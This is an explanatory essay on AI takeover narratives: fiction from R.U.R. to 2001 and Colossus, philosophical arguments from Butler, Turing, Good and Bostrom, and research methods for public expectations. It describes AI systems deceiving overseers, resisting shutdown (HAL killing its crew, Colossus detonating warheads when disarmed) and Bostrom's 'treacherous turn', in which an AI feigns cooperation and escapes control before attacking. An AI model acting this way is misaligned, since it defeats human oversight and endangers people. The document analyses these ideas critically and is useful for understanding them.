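# Stories of AI Takeover and Human Resistance, and What Shapes Public Expectations of Superintelligence

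## What an AI takeover story is and how expectations are studied

An AI takeover is an event or process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain the power to decide humanity's future, whether by force, deception or gradual transfer. The idea is older than the computer, and in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) traces it to the novelist Samuel Butler, who alluded in 1863 to machines dominating humanity. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot" and depicted a revolt of manufactured workers. In 1950, Alan Turing, a mathematician and a founder of computer science, gave a warning similar to Butler's. Philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters now tell takeover stories alongside screenwriters, and pollsters ask the public how much they believe these stories.

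An AI takeover story is a narrative, an account with actors, causes and a sequence of events. The leading actor is usually a superintelligence, an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, but it doesn't have to be. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control to fairly modest systems. If faulty software ran a city's food deliveries, residents might go hungry even though engineers could switch it off at any time. Chin and colleagues also object that it is not always clear how losing control of AI would lead to losing everything else people care about, as writers on AI often assume.

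Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. An older definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "Earth-originating intelligent life" instead of humanity. Machines built on Earth arguably fit that description, so a future in which they replaced people and flourished might not count as a catastrophe under his definition. A 2015 technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, suggested sometimes saying "extinction risk" because everyone understands it, but that term leaves out catastrophes that people survive.

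The most important of those outcomes is disempowerment, humanity's loss of control over its own future, with or without extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish permanent disempowerment from extinction and irreversible collapse, and note that it could coexist with material prosperity. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. People suffer domination when AI systems hold illegitimate power over them, incapacitation when they can no longer feed themselves or build a decent life, and disenfranchisement when humanity loses its influence over where civilisation goes. A comfortable population with no say in anything important would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated.

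Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment is the standard short example of a sudden takeover. Someone gives a superintelligence the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. People might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and their bodies contain usable material, so it kills them first, though it does not hate them. Kasirzadeh calls such abrupt catastrophes "decisive".

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow takeover. Companies that keep humans in charge of hiring and investment lose ground to companies that hand those decisions to AI. Wages gradually disappear. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI profits, so they have less reason to heed citizens whose work they no longer need. The economy may grow throughout, and nobody can say on which day humans lost control. Slow stories can also end abruptly. In Kasirzadeh's "accumulative"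 version, smaller harms such as manipulation and lost trust weaken society until a further shock makes it collapse.

Bales reserves the word "takeover" for AI systems actively seizing power. He treats the slow version, in which the world grows too complex for humans to steer, as a different way humans could be disempowered. Most people probably picture something closer to his narrower sense when they hear "AI takeover," which is a reason to be careful with any poll that uses the phrase.

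### One plot, three kinds of claim

A novel, a philosopher's thought experiment and a forecaster's scenario can all describe a machine that deceives its makers and escapes. The novelist offers entertainment, perhaps with a warning, and is not wrong if nothing like it ever happens. The philosopher claims that something is possible. If the paperclip story is coherent, that one case is enough to show that great intelligence does not guarantee humane goals. The forecaster claims that something is probable, often by a certain date, and needs evidence about the actual world to support the claim.

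Probability is much harder to establish, because every step in the story needs its own support. Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. Added detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true exactly as told. The low probability of one sequence is only limited evidence against takeover, because other sequences can lead to the same outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one step does not support the rest of a pathway, and that if one pathway is blocked, the others still need to be examined.

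*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper whose authors take the danger seriously, combines the two kinds of claim. It argues that if AI progress feeds on itself, AI systems will outsmart humans, and that if their goals then conflict with human interests, they may prefer to be in charge and may disempower the people trying to control them. The same passage reports that leading experts see the risk as substantial. Most of the dispute between believers and sceptics is over whether a takeover that may happen is also a substantial risk.

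Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found bold claims with thin support and little attention to infrastructure, institutions or politics. In their view, nobody can prove or disprove the futures these papers describe, only judge how plausible they are. That seems too strong, because researchers can already test parts of these scenarios, such as whether AI systems deceive their overseers, even if they can't test the final outcome.

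People who tell AI takeover stories do not always say which kind of claim they are making. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a critical essay in the magazine Noema, argues that what used to be a thought experiment "now serves as a quasi-political forecast". *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) recommends asking who is telling an AI story, in what genre and for what purpose. These questions apply equally well to stories from film studios, campaign groups and companies raising money.

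### Imagining, expecting, fearing and wanting

Audiences respond to takeover stories in several ways. In *Envisioning AI futures*, an interview study with students in Budapest, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) distinguish imagination, which is what people can envision, from expectation, which is what they think likely. Fear and policy preferences are also separate responses, but surveys and headlines often conflate all four.

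Suppose an interviewer asks Ruth, an invented 52-year-old pharmacist, to picture AI going badly wrong. She describes a war between people and robots, having watched *The Terminator* more than once, but puts the chance of such a war at one in a hundred. She expects that in twenty years software will make most of the decisions at her hospital and her bank, and the staff will sign them off. Neither prospect worries her much, but she fears that her son, a junior accountant, will not find work. Yet when asked about policy, she says governments should ban the building of a superintelligence, because she thinks a one-in-a-hundred chance of everybody dying is far too high.

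If researchers ask Ruth only whether she worries about AI, she says yes, and a careless reader wrongly counts her among the people who fear a robot uprising. If they ask only whether she supports a ban, she says yes again, and a campaigner wrongly concludes that she expects extinction.

Ruth's view of the ban is coherent. Kasirzadeh notes that "risk" can mean an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, or its probability multiplied by the loss it would cause. In her example of the last sense, a 1 percent chance of bad medical advice that costs $500,000 is an expected loss of $5,000. Ruth applies the same reasoning to a far larger loss. Other people combine the four attitudes differently. An engineer who holds successionism, the view that replacing humans with machine minds could be acceptable or good, may expect a takeover, feel no fear and oppose any ban.

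### The sociology of expectations

The sociology of expectations holds that what the public expects matters, because shared ideas of the future affect which technologies people build and how they govern them. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003), an early statement of the approach, proposes studying how people imagine the future instead of trying to predict it. Brown and Michael took the transplanting of animal organs into people as their case. They studied how hopes for the surgery had changed over the years and what people did with those hopes, leaving aside whether it would ever work.

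A promise about a new technology attracts money, talented people and official respect, which make the promise easier to keep. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) applies this account to essays by leading developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans in all areas. But this mechanism often fails. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars founded in 2002 to study such dynamics, observes that early hype often far exceeds what follows.

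A belief can sometimes make itself true. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run, in which customers who think a sound bank is about to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. AI takeover fits this pattern less neatly, because belief alone cannot produce a machine capable of ruling. But Kulveit and colleagues describe one such loop, which they call "anticipatory disinvestment". When firms and students expect AI to take over a task, they stop paying to train people for it, which makes reliance on AI more likely.

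Fear can have the opposite effect, because alarmed people demand caution and regulation. A warning that people heed may therefore later look like a wrong forecast. Jedlička goes further and proposes that anticipation of very advanced AI could by itself upend society before the technology arrives. He offers historical parallels as illustrations, so the idea is still a hypothesis.

The best-known term in this literature is "sociotechnical imaginary", which means a vision of a desirable future, attainable through science and technology, that a group shares, institutions keep stable and people perform in public. *Shaping the future*, a review of 306 papers by Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, explains that Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim coined the term in 2009 with nations in mind, and that Jasanoff widened it in 2015 to cover groups such as companies and social movements. A takeover story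 fits the definition poorly, since few people find its future desirable. But rejecting a technology can also unite a group. Research presented by the Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard describes how Austria came to see itself as a country free of certain technologies, such as nuclear power and genetically modified food.

Several visions of AI now compete. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), predictions of doom shape funding and policy priorities within effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited resources, while "accelerationists" use a promise of progress to argue against regulation. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that enthusiasts and doomsayers reinforce the same picture of an all-powerful machine. That may be true, but an expectation that serves somebody's interests can still be correct.

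Evidence that takeover stories have changed policy is suggestive at best. Bareis and colleagues cite a September 2023 speech to the European Parliament in which Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction issued by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. They also cite SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harms from AI that the Center helped to draft. These examples show that a phrase spread far and that a story can reach a legislature, but the governor vetoed the bill.

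### What each research method can establish

Researchers who want to know what the public expects mostly choose among four methods, and each answers a different question.

In a representative poll, pollsters ask the same questions of a sample that matches the population in traits such as age, sex and education. The results estimate how many people would choose a given answer at a given time, and repeating the poll with the same wording can track change. For a simple random sample of n people, if a share p give some answer, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 respondents split evenly, that is about three percentage points either way. The formula covers only random sampling error, so it does not account for slanted questions or for respondents who may never have thought about superintelligence before being asked and gave an opinion to be polite. A single poll also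 cannot show why people answer as they do.

To find out what causes people's expectations, researchers use survey experiments, which randomly assign respondents to different texts, wordings or question orders. Suppose 1,000 people read a takeover story and another 1,000 read about gardening, and 48 percent of the first group but 40 percent of the second then call a takeover likely. The margin of error on the difference is about four points, so chance alone would rarely produce an eight-point gap. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so the story is the best explanation. Researchers use the same design to study framing, which presents the same matter in different words or from a different angle, and priming, which brings a subject to mind before a question. The weakness of these experiments is that they differ so much from ordinary life. An effect measured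 five minutes after one short text may be gone in a week, and it is little evidence of how thirty years of films affect people.

In a before-and-after survey, researchers question the same people before and after they watch a film, hear a lecture or use a chatbot. Unlike a single poll, this shows whose answers changed and by how much. Without a comparison group, though, it cannot show that the film, lecture or chatbot caused the change. A big news story may have broken in between, the first questionnaire may have set people thinking, the least interested may have dropped out, and some will give the answer they think the organisers want.

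In a semi-structured interview, the researcher works from a prepared list of topics but follows up on whatever the person raises. This is the best way to learn how people reason, which examples they use and what they mean by a word like "takeover". It can also separate ideas that a questionnaire blurs together. Vicsek and Pinter, for example, asked their students in one part of the interview what they could imagine and in another what they expected. Interviews cannot show how common a view is in a country, because the samples are small and rarely random. Chubb and colleagues interviewed 25 scholars about the dominant stories about AI, and note that the results describe which stories those scholars believe are dominant, which may differ from the stories actually in circulation.

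## Takeover in fiction: why the machines turn and how it ends

A fictional takeover usually has four parts: a reason for building the machine, something that turns it against people, a route to power and an ending. Writers vary the second part most, and five works from 1909 to 1970 show the main types. In these works, manufactured servants rebel, a ship's computer receives conflicting instructions, a defence system imposes peace by force, robots overprotect people, and a civilisation comes to depend on a machine that nobody understands any more.

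Stories of artificial servants are far older than these. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report on workshops with more than 150 experts, begins with Homer's *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus has golden attendants who think, speak and serve him faithfully. Medieval scholars were rumoured to have a bronze head that could answer any question. Those tales end badly, sometimes with a terrified layperson destroying the head. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) gave later writers their model of a creation that rises against its maker, although her creature is flesh and blood.

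### Servants who rebel

In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the Rossum company makes artificial workers from living tissue on a remote island and sells them worldwide. The general manager, Domin, admits that these Robots put people out of work, but promises they will abolish poverty and free everyone from labour within a decade. *Why Do Robots Rebel?* (Higbie, 2012) traces the trouble to improvements in the product. The first Robots felt no pain and let the factory machinery crush their limbs, so the company's scientist wants to make them able to suffer. He later gives a few hundred of them other human qualities. Meanwhile, armies and police around the world use Robots against people, and fewer and fewer children are born.

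A Robot called Radius announces that he wants no master and wants to be "master over others". Domin's wife, Helena, had sent Radius to read in the library because she hoped to prove that Robots were people's equals. According to the MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’*, she saves him from the stamping mill, and he goes on to lead the revolution. The Robots spare only Alquist, a builder, because he works with his hands. They then discover that Helena has burned the formula for making Robots, so they face extinction too, until two of the most advanced fall in love and seem able to have children. Čapek disliked this ending. Higbie notes that earlier drafts of the play ended with the Robots' triumph.

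The debt to stories of slave revolt begins with the word "robot", which comes from *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their lords, itself from a word for slave. Helena first visits the island for a Humanity League that hopes to free the Robots, much as an abolitionist society might have. But Čapek also had a more recent model. Higbie places the play in the context of the strikes of the time and the Bolshevik Revolution, and its Robots have a Central Committee and issue a proclamation to the "Robots of the world". Domin plans to break their solidarity by building factories in every country to make "National Robots" that will hate one another. In the 1920s labour partisans usually sided with the Robots to some degree, while mainstream reviewers sided with the humans.

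In a slave-revolt plot like *R.U.R.*, the machines turn because they suffer and resent owners who don't care. An AI system without feelings would have no such grievance, so the play is weak evidence about what real machines might do. Its account of how the Robots gain power applies better to real machines, since people had turned factory and farm work over to the Robots and given them guns long before the rebellion.

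### Machines that follow their orders

HAL 9000, the computer that runs a Jupiter-bound spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, has no such grievance. During the voyage, only HAL knows that the mission is to investigate signs of alien intelligence. It has orders to keep this from the two astronauts who are awake, though its normal job is to give the crew accurate information. The film doesn't spell out this conflict, but Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, written alongside it, explains that the strain of concealing the truth made HAL break down.

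HAL reports a fault in a part that works perfectly. The astronauts discuss disconnecting HAL where it cannot hear them, but it reads their lips. It then kills four of the five crew members and tells the survivor, Dave Bowman, that the mission is too important to let him endanger it. HAL doesn't need to seize power, because it already operates the doors and the life support. Bowman gets back into the ship and removes HAL's memory units one by one while HAL tells him it is afraid. Better instructions might have prevented this, since the mission planners gave HAL two duties and no rule for what to do when they conflicted.

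In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the planners give a computer clear instructions, and it takes over while carrying them out. They had assumed, without saying so, that they would still be in charge. The American government hands its nuclear missiles to the computer, Colossus, to prevent war, and seals it inside a mountain so that nobody can tamper with it. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles until it is restored. Engineers then secretly try to disarm the warheads, and Colossus responds by detonating two of them in their silos. Finally, it offers humanity a choice between peace under its rule and death, and predicts that people will come to love it. The film ends with its designer, Charles Forbin, swearing that he never will.

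In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", robots take over by following their only directive, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They hardly need weapons, because they win over a small town by being better servants than any other robots on sale. They then forbid anything that carries even a slight risk of injury, including nearly everything worth doing. If people are unhappy, the robots operate on their brains. Sledge, who invented the robots to save humanity from its own wars, tries to destroy the computer that controls them. He fails, and they cut the memory of it out of his brain. After seeing this, the main character, Underhill, hastily assures the robots that he is perfectly happy. At the end, the townspeople are fed and safe, but humans have permanently lost control over important decisions.

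In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", civilization collapses without the Machine ever turning against people. They live alone in underground cells, where the Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation. They come to worship it, and nobody alive understands all of it. A young man named Kuno, who has climbed to the surface, warns his mother that the Machine is failing. The music develops faults and the bath water begins to smell, but people get used to both, and the apparatus that makes repairs is itself broken. When the Machine stops, everyone who depends on it dies, and only some exiles on the surface survive.

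Forster's Machine has no evident wish to rule, so his story is a borderline case of AI takeover. It is also the closest of the five to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which each step is convenient and no enemy appears. In all five works, people hand over most of the power before anything goes wrong, and they clearly get it back only in *2001*.

### Four hopes and the fears that go with them

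*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) is the best-known attempt to classify such stories. The two Cambridge researchers surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted what they found into four hopes, each paired with a parallel fear.

| Hope | Fear | How the hope becomes the fear |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity | People who use machines to live longer lose their identity and become more machine than human |
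| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence | Machines that free people from work put them out of work |
| Gratification: every desire satisfied | Alienation | People come to prefer machines to one another |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising | The power that AI gave a people turns against them |

Which side of a pair a story falls on depends on whether humans keep control of the machine. Colossus gives the American government the strongest defence in the world while it obeys, then uses the same missiles to keep Americans in submission once it stops. In a Cambridge lecture, Dihal explains that control is so hard to keep in these stories because machines would need humanlike qualities to fulfil our hopes, and those qualities would also leave them free to refuse. Helena wanted a Robot who could understand everything he read, but such a Robot could also decide that he wanted no master.

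An analysis of film subtitles drawn from a collection of more than 100,000 files offers some independent support. According to the Royal Society, it identified control, or the loss of it, as a recurring motif in films about AI.

"Control", though, can mean either that the machine does as it is told or that the people it affects have a say in what it is told. A factory owner may have perfect control over the machines that make the workers obsolete. Williamson's robots always follow their directive, but the people they look after have no control. Making machines obedient would prevent the revolt in *R.U.R.* but not the takeover in "With Folded Hands".

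The number 300 can make the scheme look more like a measurement than it is. The abstract describes the works only as fictional and non-fictional, and gives no rule for choosing them. *Scary Robots*, a paper from the same year, describes the scheme's scope as "Anglophone Western narratives". The study therefore shows that a great many English-language works fit into four pairs, but not what share of all AI stories end in an uprising, or whether readers in Lagos or Seoul would recognise the same hopes.

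The categories are also a matter of interpretation. *R.U.R.* belongs under both obsolescence and uprising, and "The Machine Stops" fits both ease and alienation. *2001* fits awkwardly, because HAL's breakdown results more from badly drafted orders than from anyone's wish for dominance. The scheme sorts stories by what people want and dread, and is much less informative about the fault that causes the disaster. *Helen A'Loy and other tales of female automata* (2019), a response to Cave and Dihal, offers a gendered reading of the same hopes and fears. This is a fair point, since hopes for "gratification" in particular depend on who is imagining them. In the film *Ex Machina*, for instance, the maker of a female robot chooses a man to judge whether she has humanlike intelligence, partly because that man would find her attractive.

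### Why screen machines hate people

The most famous machines in film are crueller than most of those above, partly because conflict holds an audience. The Royal Society points out that a perfect world makes a dull story. Film and television also need bodies on the screen, and the simplest way to put an intelligent machine into a human drama is to have an actor play it. Viewers sympathise with the robots in the series *Westworld* because they are watching people express human emotions. Studios also have a financial incentive to repeat what has worked. Lana Wachowski, who co-directed *The Matrix*, has complained that studios approve new films on the basis of past ones, and the *Terminator* films have been appearing since 1984.

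A long fight also helps the plot because it gives the heroes time to lose, regroup and find the enemy's weakness. The machine therefore has to be strong enough to frighten them but careless enough to leave them alive. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher behind the paperclip example, uses the term "good-story bias" for the general tendency to find a scenario more believable when it would make a good plot.

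In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence kills people only as a by-product of making paperclips. It would have no reason to enslave or taunt anyone, and if it were far more capable than its opponents, the struggle might be over before most of them noticed it, which would leave little for a film to show. *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (Baker, 2024), which applies Cave and Dihal's pairs to popular films, quotes Bostrom's warning that treating a superintelligence as humanlike is "a most fecund source of misconceptions". Theories of a slower takeover allow decades for the change, but they usually have no villain or decisive battle either.

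Fiction has something in common with these theories. HAL, Colossus and Williamson's robots act without malice. They pursue goals that people gave them and remove whoever interferes, which is much of what the theorists fear. But their goals still concern human beings. A machine meant to keep people safe or at peace needs some of them alive, unlike a paperclip maker. Fictional machines also explain themselves, often at length, because the audience has to know what is happening.

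Another explanation for the power-hungry machine comes from human history. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, argues that fears of superintelligence draw on the habit of equating intelligence with dominance. The Royal Society's report similarly suggests that the fear of AI rule may echo the way some groups justified ruling others by claiming to be cleverer. This could explain why audiences so readily accept that a brilliant machine would want to be in charge, though it does not settle whether one would.

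Isaac Asimov disliked stories about rebellious robots and called the fear behind them the "Frankenstein complex". In 1942 he gave his own robots Three Laws: never harm a human or let one come to harm, obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and protect yourself unless that conflicts with the other two. Kemiksiz (2019), in *Materials of Imagination*, cites laboratory experiments with real robots that use the laws, and a US Navy report has also referred to them. Dihal finds this "slightly terrifying". In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, she calls the laws a storytelling device and says that if they worked perfectly, there would be no story.

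Asimov kept finding problems with his Three Laws of Robotics. In a later novel, a robot reprograms itself to put the good of humanity above the safety of any individual, which is close to the reasoning of Colossus. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem complained that Asimov had merely turned the old demon into a hero "doomed to eternal goodness by engineers". Kemiksiz quotes Asimov as saying that machines should replace us once they are intelligent enough to do so.

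### Are Japanese robots friendlier?

Many writers treat the murderous machine as a Western obsession. *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), which announced a Royal Society report, raises the question of why Western stories mostly show hyper-aggressive figures like the Terminator, while Japanese fiction more often presents intelligent machines as friends or tools. Its Japanese example is Doraemon, a plump robot cat.

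Some history supports the claim. *R.U.R.* opened in Tokyo in 1923, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Short, Strange Life of the First Friendly Robot*, so Japanese audiences met the rebellious Robot early. Five years later, the biologist Makoto Nishimura presented Gakutensoku in Kyoto. The giant automaton, whose name means "learning from the laws of nature", ran on compressed air, changed its facial expression and wrote words. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes it as an inspiring friend to man, in contrast to Čapek's slaves. Mighty Atom, the robot boy known in English as Astro Boy, became a friendly comic-book hero in 1952.

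But the comparison rests on very few characters. The Royal Society's report covers the English-speaking West and mentions Japan mainly to show why future research should compare cultures. Besides Doraemon and Mighty Atom, it names Tetsujin-28, a remote-controlled giant robot whose friendliness presumably depends on who controls it. The contrast also depends on which Western robots are chosen, since Doraemon looks gentle beside the Terminator but much less distinctive beside R2-D2 or WALL-E. Japanese stories also include robot uprisings. In the film *Doraemon: Nobita and the Tin Labyrinth*, a thinking robot rebels and jails the humans.

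The usual explanation for the difference is that Shinto and Buddhism make Japanese people more willing to see spirit in objects. Some roboticists in Japan say this too, but they have a stake in it. Sabanovic (2014), in *Inventing Japan’s ‘robotics culture’*, used interviews, observation and published documents to examine how robotics researchers helped construct the culture that supposedly explains their work. *Agency, Politics, and Ideology in the Histories of Japanese Robotics*, a paper for a July 2026 conference of historians of science, goes further and argues that histories of this kind served conservative rhetoric. Neither work counts friendly robots in fiction, so the difference in stories could still be real, but both cast doubt on explaining it by an ancient national character.

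National traditions also borrow from one another. Kemiksiz spent nine months in a Japanese robotics laboratory and describes how ideas from science fiction, including Asimov's laws, help shape humanoid robots there.

"Western" is too broad a label as well. The play that established the robot uprising was Czech. Cave and Dihal's edited collection *Imagining AI* (2023) has separate chapters on French, Italian, German, Polish and Soviet visions of AI, and its Soviet chapter distinguishes the "evil robot" from the "funny robot". In the Soviet film *Teens in the Universe* (1974), robots try to make people happy by removing the traits that seem to prevent happiness, including the drive to reproduce, and the population dies out. An American had written nearly the same plot in 1947. In Poland, the critic Antoni Smuszkiewicz observed in 1990 that the robot uprising had declined as a serious theme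 but survived in parody.

Japan's most famous robots are probably friendlier than Hollywood's. Finding out whether Japanese fiction as a whole is friendlier to robots would require comparing a fair sample of stories from each country.

### Friendly machines with great power

A friendly machine may hold as much power as a hostile one. In Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a computer called Mike becomes conscious, befriends a technician and helps the Moon's colonists win their independence. Mike's personality vanishes near the end of the war, leaving only an ordinary computer, so the colonists never have to live with a friendly machine that controls nearly everything.

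In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, kind and vastly intelligent machines called Minds run a society whose people live in comfort and do more or less as they like. The Minds make most of the decisions that matter. If humanity came under such a system, it would have undergone an AI takeover, but many readers would be happy to live there.

Both kinds of machine still appear on screen. In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), an AI called the Entity seizes the nuclear weapons of one country after another until the hero traps it. The television series *Murderbot* (2025) follows a security android that disables the device forcing it to obey. It could now kill the people it works for, but it keeps protecting them, with some irritation, and mostly wants to be left alone to watch soap operas.

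## Takeover as told by philosophers and AI researchers

Philosophers and AI researchers turn many of the novelists' plots into arguments about the real world. In most of these arguments, one premise has much less support than the others.

### Butler's evolving machines and Turing's learning machine

Samuel Butler read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* while living in New Zealand, and in June 1863 he wrote to a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius. His letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, describes machinery as a new kingdom of life that began with the lever and evolves far faster than plants or animals. Butler gives the example of watches, which descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction. In his account, usefulness takes the place of natural selection, because people keep and improve the machines that serve them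 best. People also keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and Butler expected this power to become the machines' equivalent of intellect.

In this story, people slowly become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and nobody rebels. Butler thought the machines would treat people kindly, because machines need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones.

For this to come true, machines must go on improving faster than people, the improvement must eventually produce something like a mind, and the superior party must end up in charge. Butler gives the least support for the last of these. If machines survive because they are useful to people, the survivors should be useful, just as dogs bred for obedience mostly obey. Butler answers that more people every day spend their lives tending machines, and that a society that can't give up its machines is already their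 servant. But people can't do without wheat either, and wheat doesn't control them, because it doesn't make decisions. People lose control through dependence only if the thing they depend on also makes decisions.

Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), set in a country that has destroyed its machines, addresses another problem with the letter's argument, which is that machines cannot breed. A learned Erewhonian points out that nobody says red clover has no reproductive system just because it needs the bumblebee to reproduce, and suggests that people could play the same role for machines. Some reviewers thought Butler was mocking Darwin. He denied it, though his joking tone makes it hard to tell how much of the argument he believed.

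Alan Turing cited *Erewhon* in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme in 1951. Most of the talk is about how to educate a machine. A schoolmaster who knows nothing about how it works inside would teach the machine with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. In the last paragraph, Turing assumes that such machines are possible and considers the consequences. He argued that they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", would not die, and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage. He thought intellectuals who feared for their jobs were probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines.

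Turing moves from cleverer machines to machines in control in a single sentence. The machine he describes has no hands or feet and plays chess and Go. He does not explain why it would want control or how it would get it. He also does not treat the matter as urgent. *Mocking AI Panic* quotes him as calling the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote".

### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes alongside Turing during the war, supplied a reason to expect the change to be fast. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that a machine good enough to design a better machine would set off an "explosion". He gave the full argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has six steps:

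1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities.
2. People will build one.
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
4. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
5. Each new machine will do the same in its turn.
6. So machine intelligence will rise very quickly and leave human intelligence far behind.

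The philosopher David Chalmers makes the argument more carefully in *The Singularity* (2010). He distinguishes three levels of AI: human-level AI, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that each level will lead to the next unless a "defeater" intervenes, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or people's deliberate decision to prevent it.

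Good's sixth step follows from the fifth only with a further premise about the size of each improvement. Suppose the first redesign raises a machine's ability by 10 points, the second by 5, the third by 2.5, and so on, with each gain half the previous one. Every machine designs a better one, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. In general, if the first gain is g and each later gain is r times the previous one, the total stays below g/(1 − r) when r is less than 1 and grows without limit when r is 1 or more. An explosion needs gains that do not shrink much over many rounds, and rounds that do not take too long.

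*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) argues that self-improving AI is unlikely to sustain the rapid growth in intelligence that the hypothesis assumes. Good ideas get harder to find once researchers have picked the easy ones. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research in the United States, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s fewer than one. Bottlenecks also limit growth. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad contrasts these limits with a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18.

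One of Thorstad's examples also supports Good's argument. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive, yet chip capacity kept doubling because companies put much more money and labour into the research. Harder problems slow progress only if effort doesn't increase enough to match, and Good's machines would supply the extra effort themselves.

Part of that feedback loop now exists, though how strongly it reinforces itself is still disputed. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, the AI company Anthropic said in its 2026 filing to sell shares that each version of its Claude model directly speeds up work on the next. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code that September. But if writing code were half the work of AI research, doing it instantly would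 only double the overall speed.

Good's six steps do not include a takeover. He wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the line usually leave out this condition. They also leave out Good's opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But in a 1998 biographical note, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because competition between countries would make the machines impossible to stop.

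### Bostrom's owl and the treacherous turn

*The unfinished fable of the sparrows*, which opens Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), is about the docility that Good hoped for. Some tired sparrows imagine how easy life would be with an owl to build their nests, look after their young and watch for the cat. Their elder, Pastus, sends the flock to find an owl's egg. Scronkfinkle, a one-eyed sparrow, asks whether they should learn to tame an owl first. Pastus replies that taming sounds very difficult, so they should start with the egg. The fable stops while two or three sparrows who stayed behind are working on taming, with no owl to practise on, and dreading the flock's return.

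As an argument, the fable supports only the modest conclusion that anyone making something stronger than themselves should first work out how to control it. It is less helpful for judging whether they will have time, because AI engineers build their systems themselves and can learn from weaker versions. The sparrows would face an owl that is already a predator, and they cannot practice by raising a series of slightly stronger birds.

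Bostrom's takeover scenario is meant to show why that practice might mislead them. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to his book, divides the scenario into four phases. First, researchers build an AI that becomes increasingly good at improving itself. Second, the AI takes over most of that work, which brings about an intelligence explosion. Third, it prepares covertly by making a long-term plan, pretending to be cooperative and escaping human control if it has to. Finally, once resistance can't succeed, it acts openly and may begin by killing people to remove the opposition. To do this, it needs what Bostrom calls superpowers, in areas such as hacking, strategy and social manipulation. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined.

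Bostrom calls the sudden change from cooperation to attack the "treacherous turn". In the passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines years in which driverless cars crash less and military robots hit fewer civilians as their software gets smarter. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. The latest system passes every test, so its makers release it, and it turns on them. It may not have been plotting from the start. Suppose its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving good answers and earning money. Later it realises that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better, and it hides the idea until nobody can interfere.

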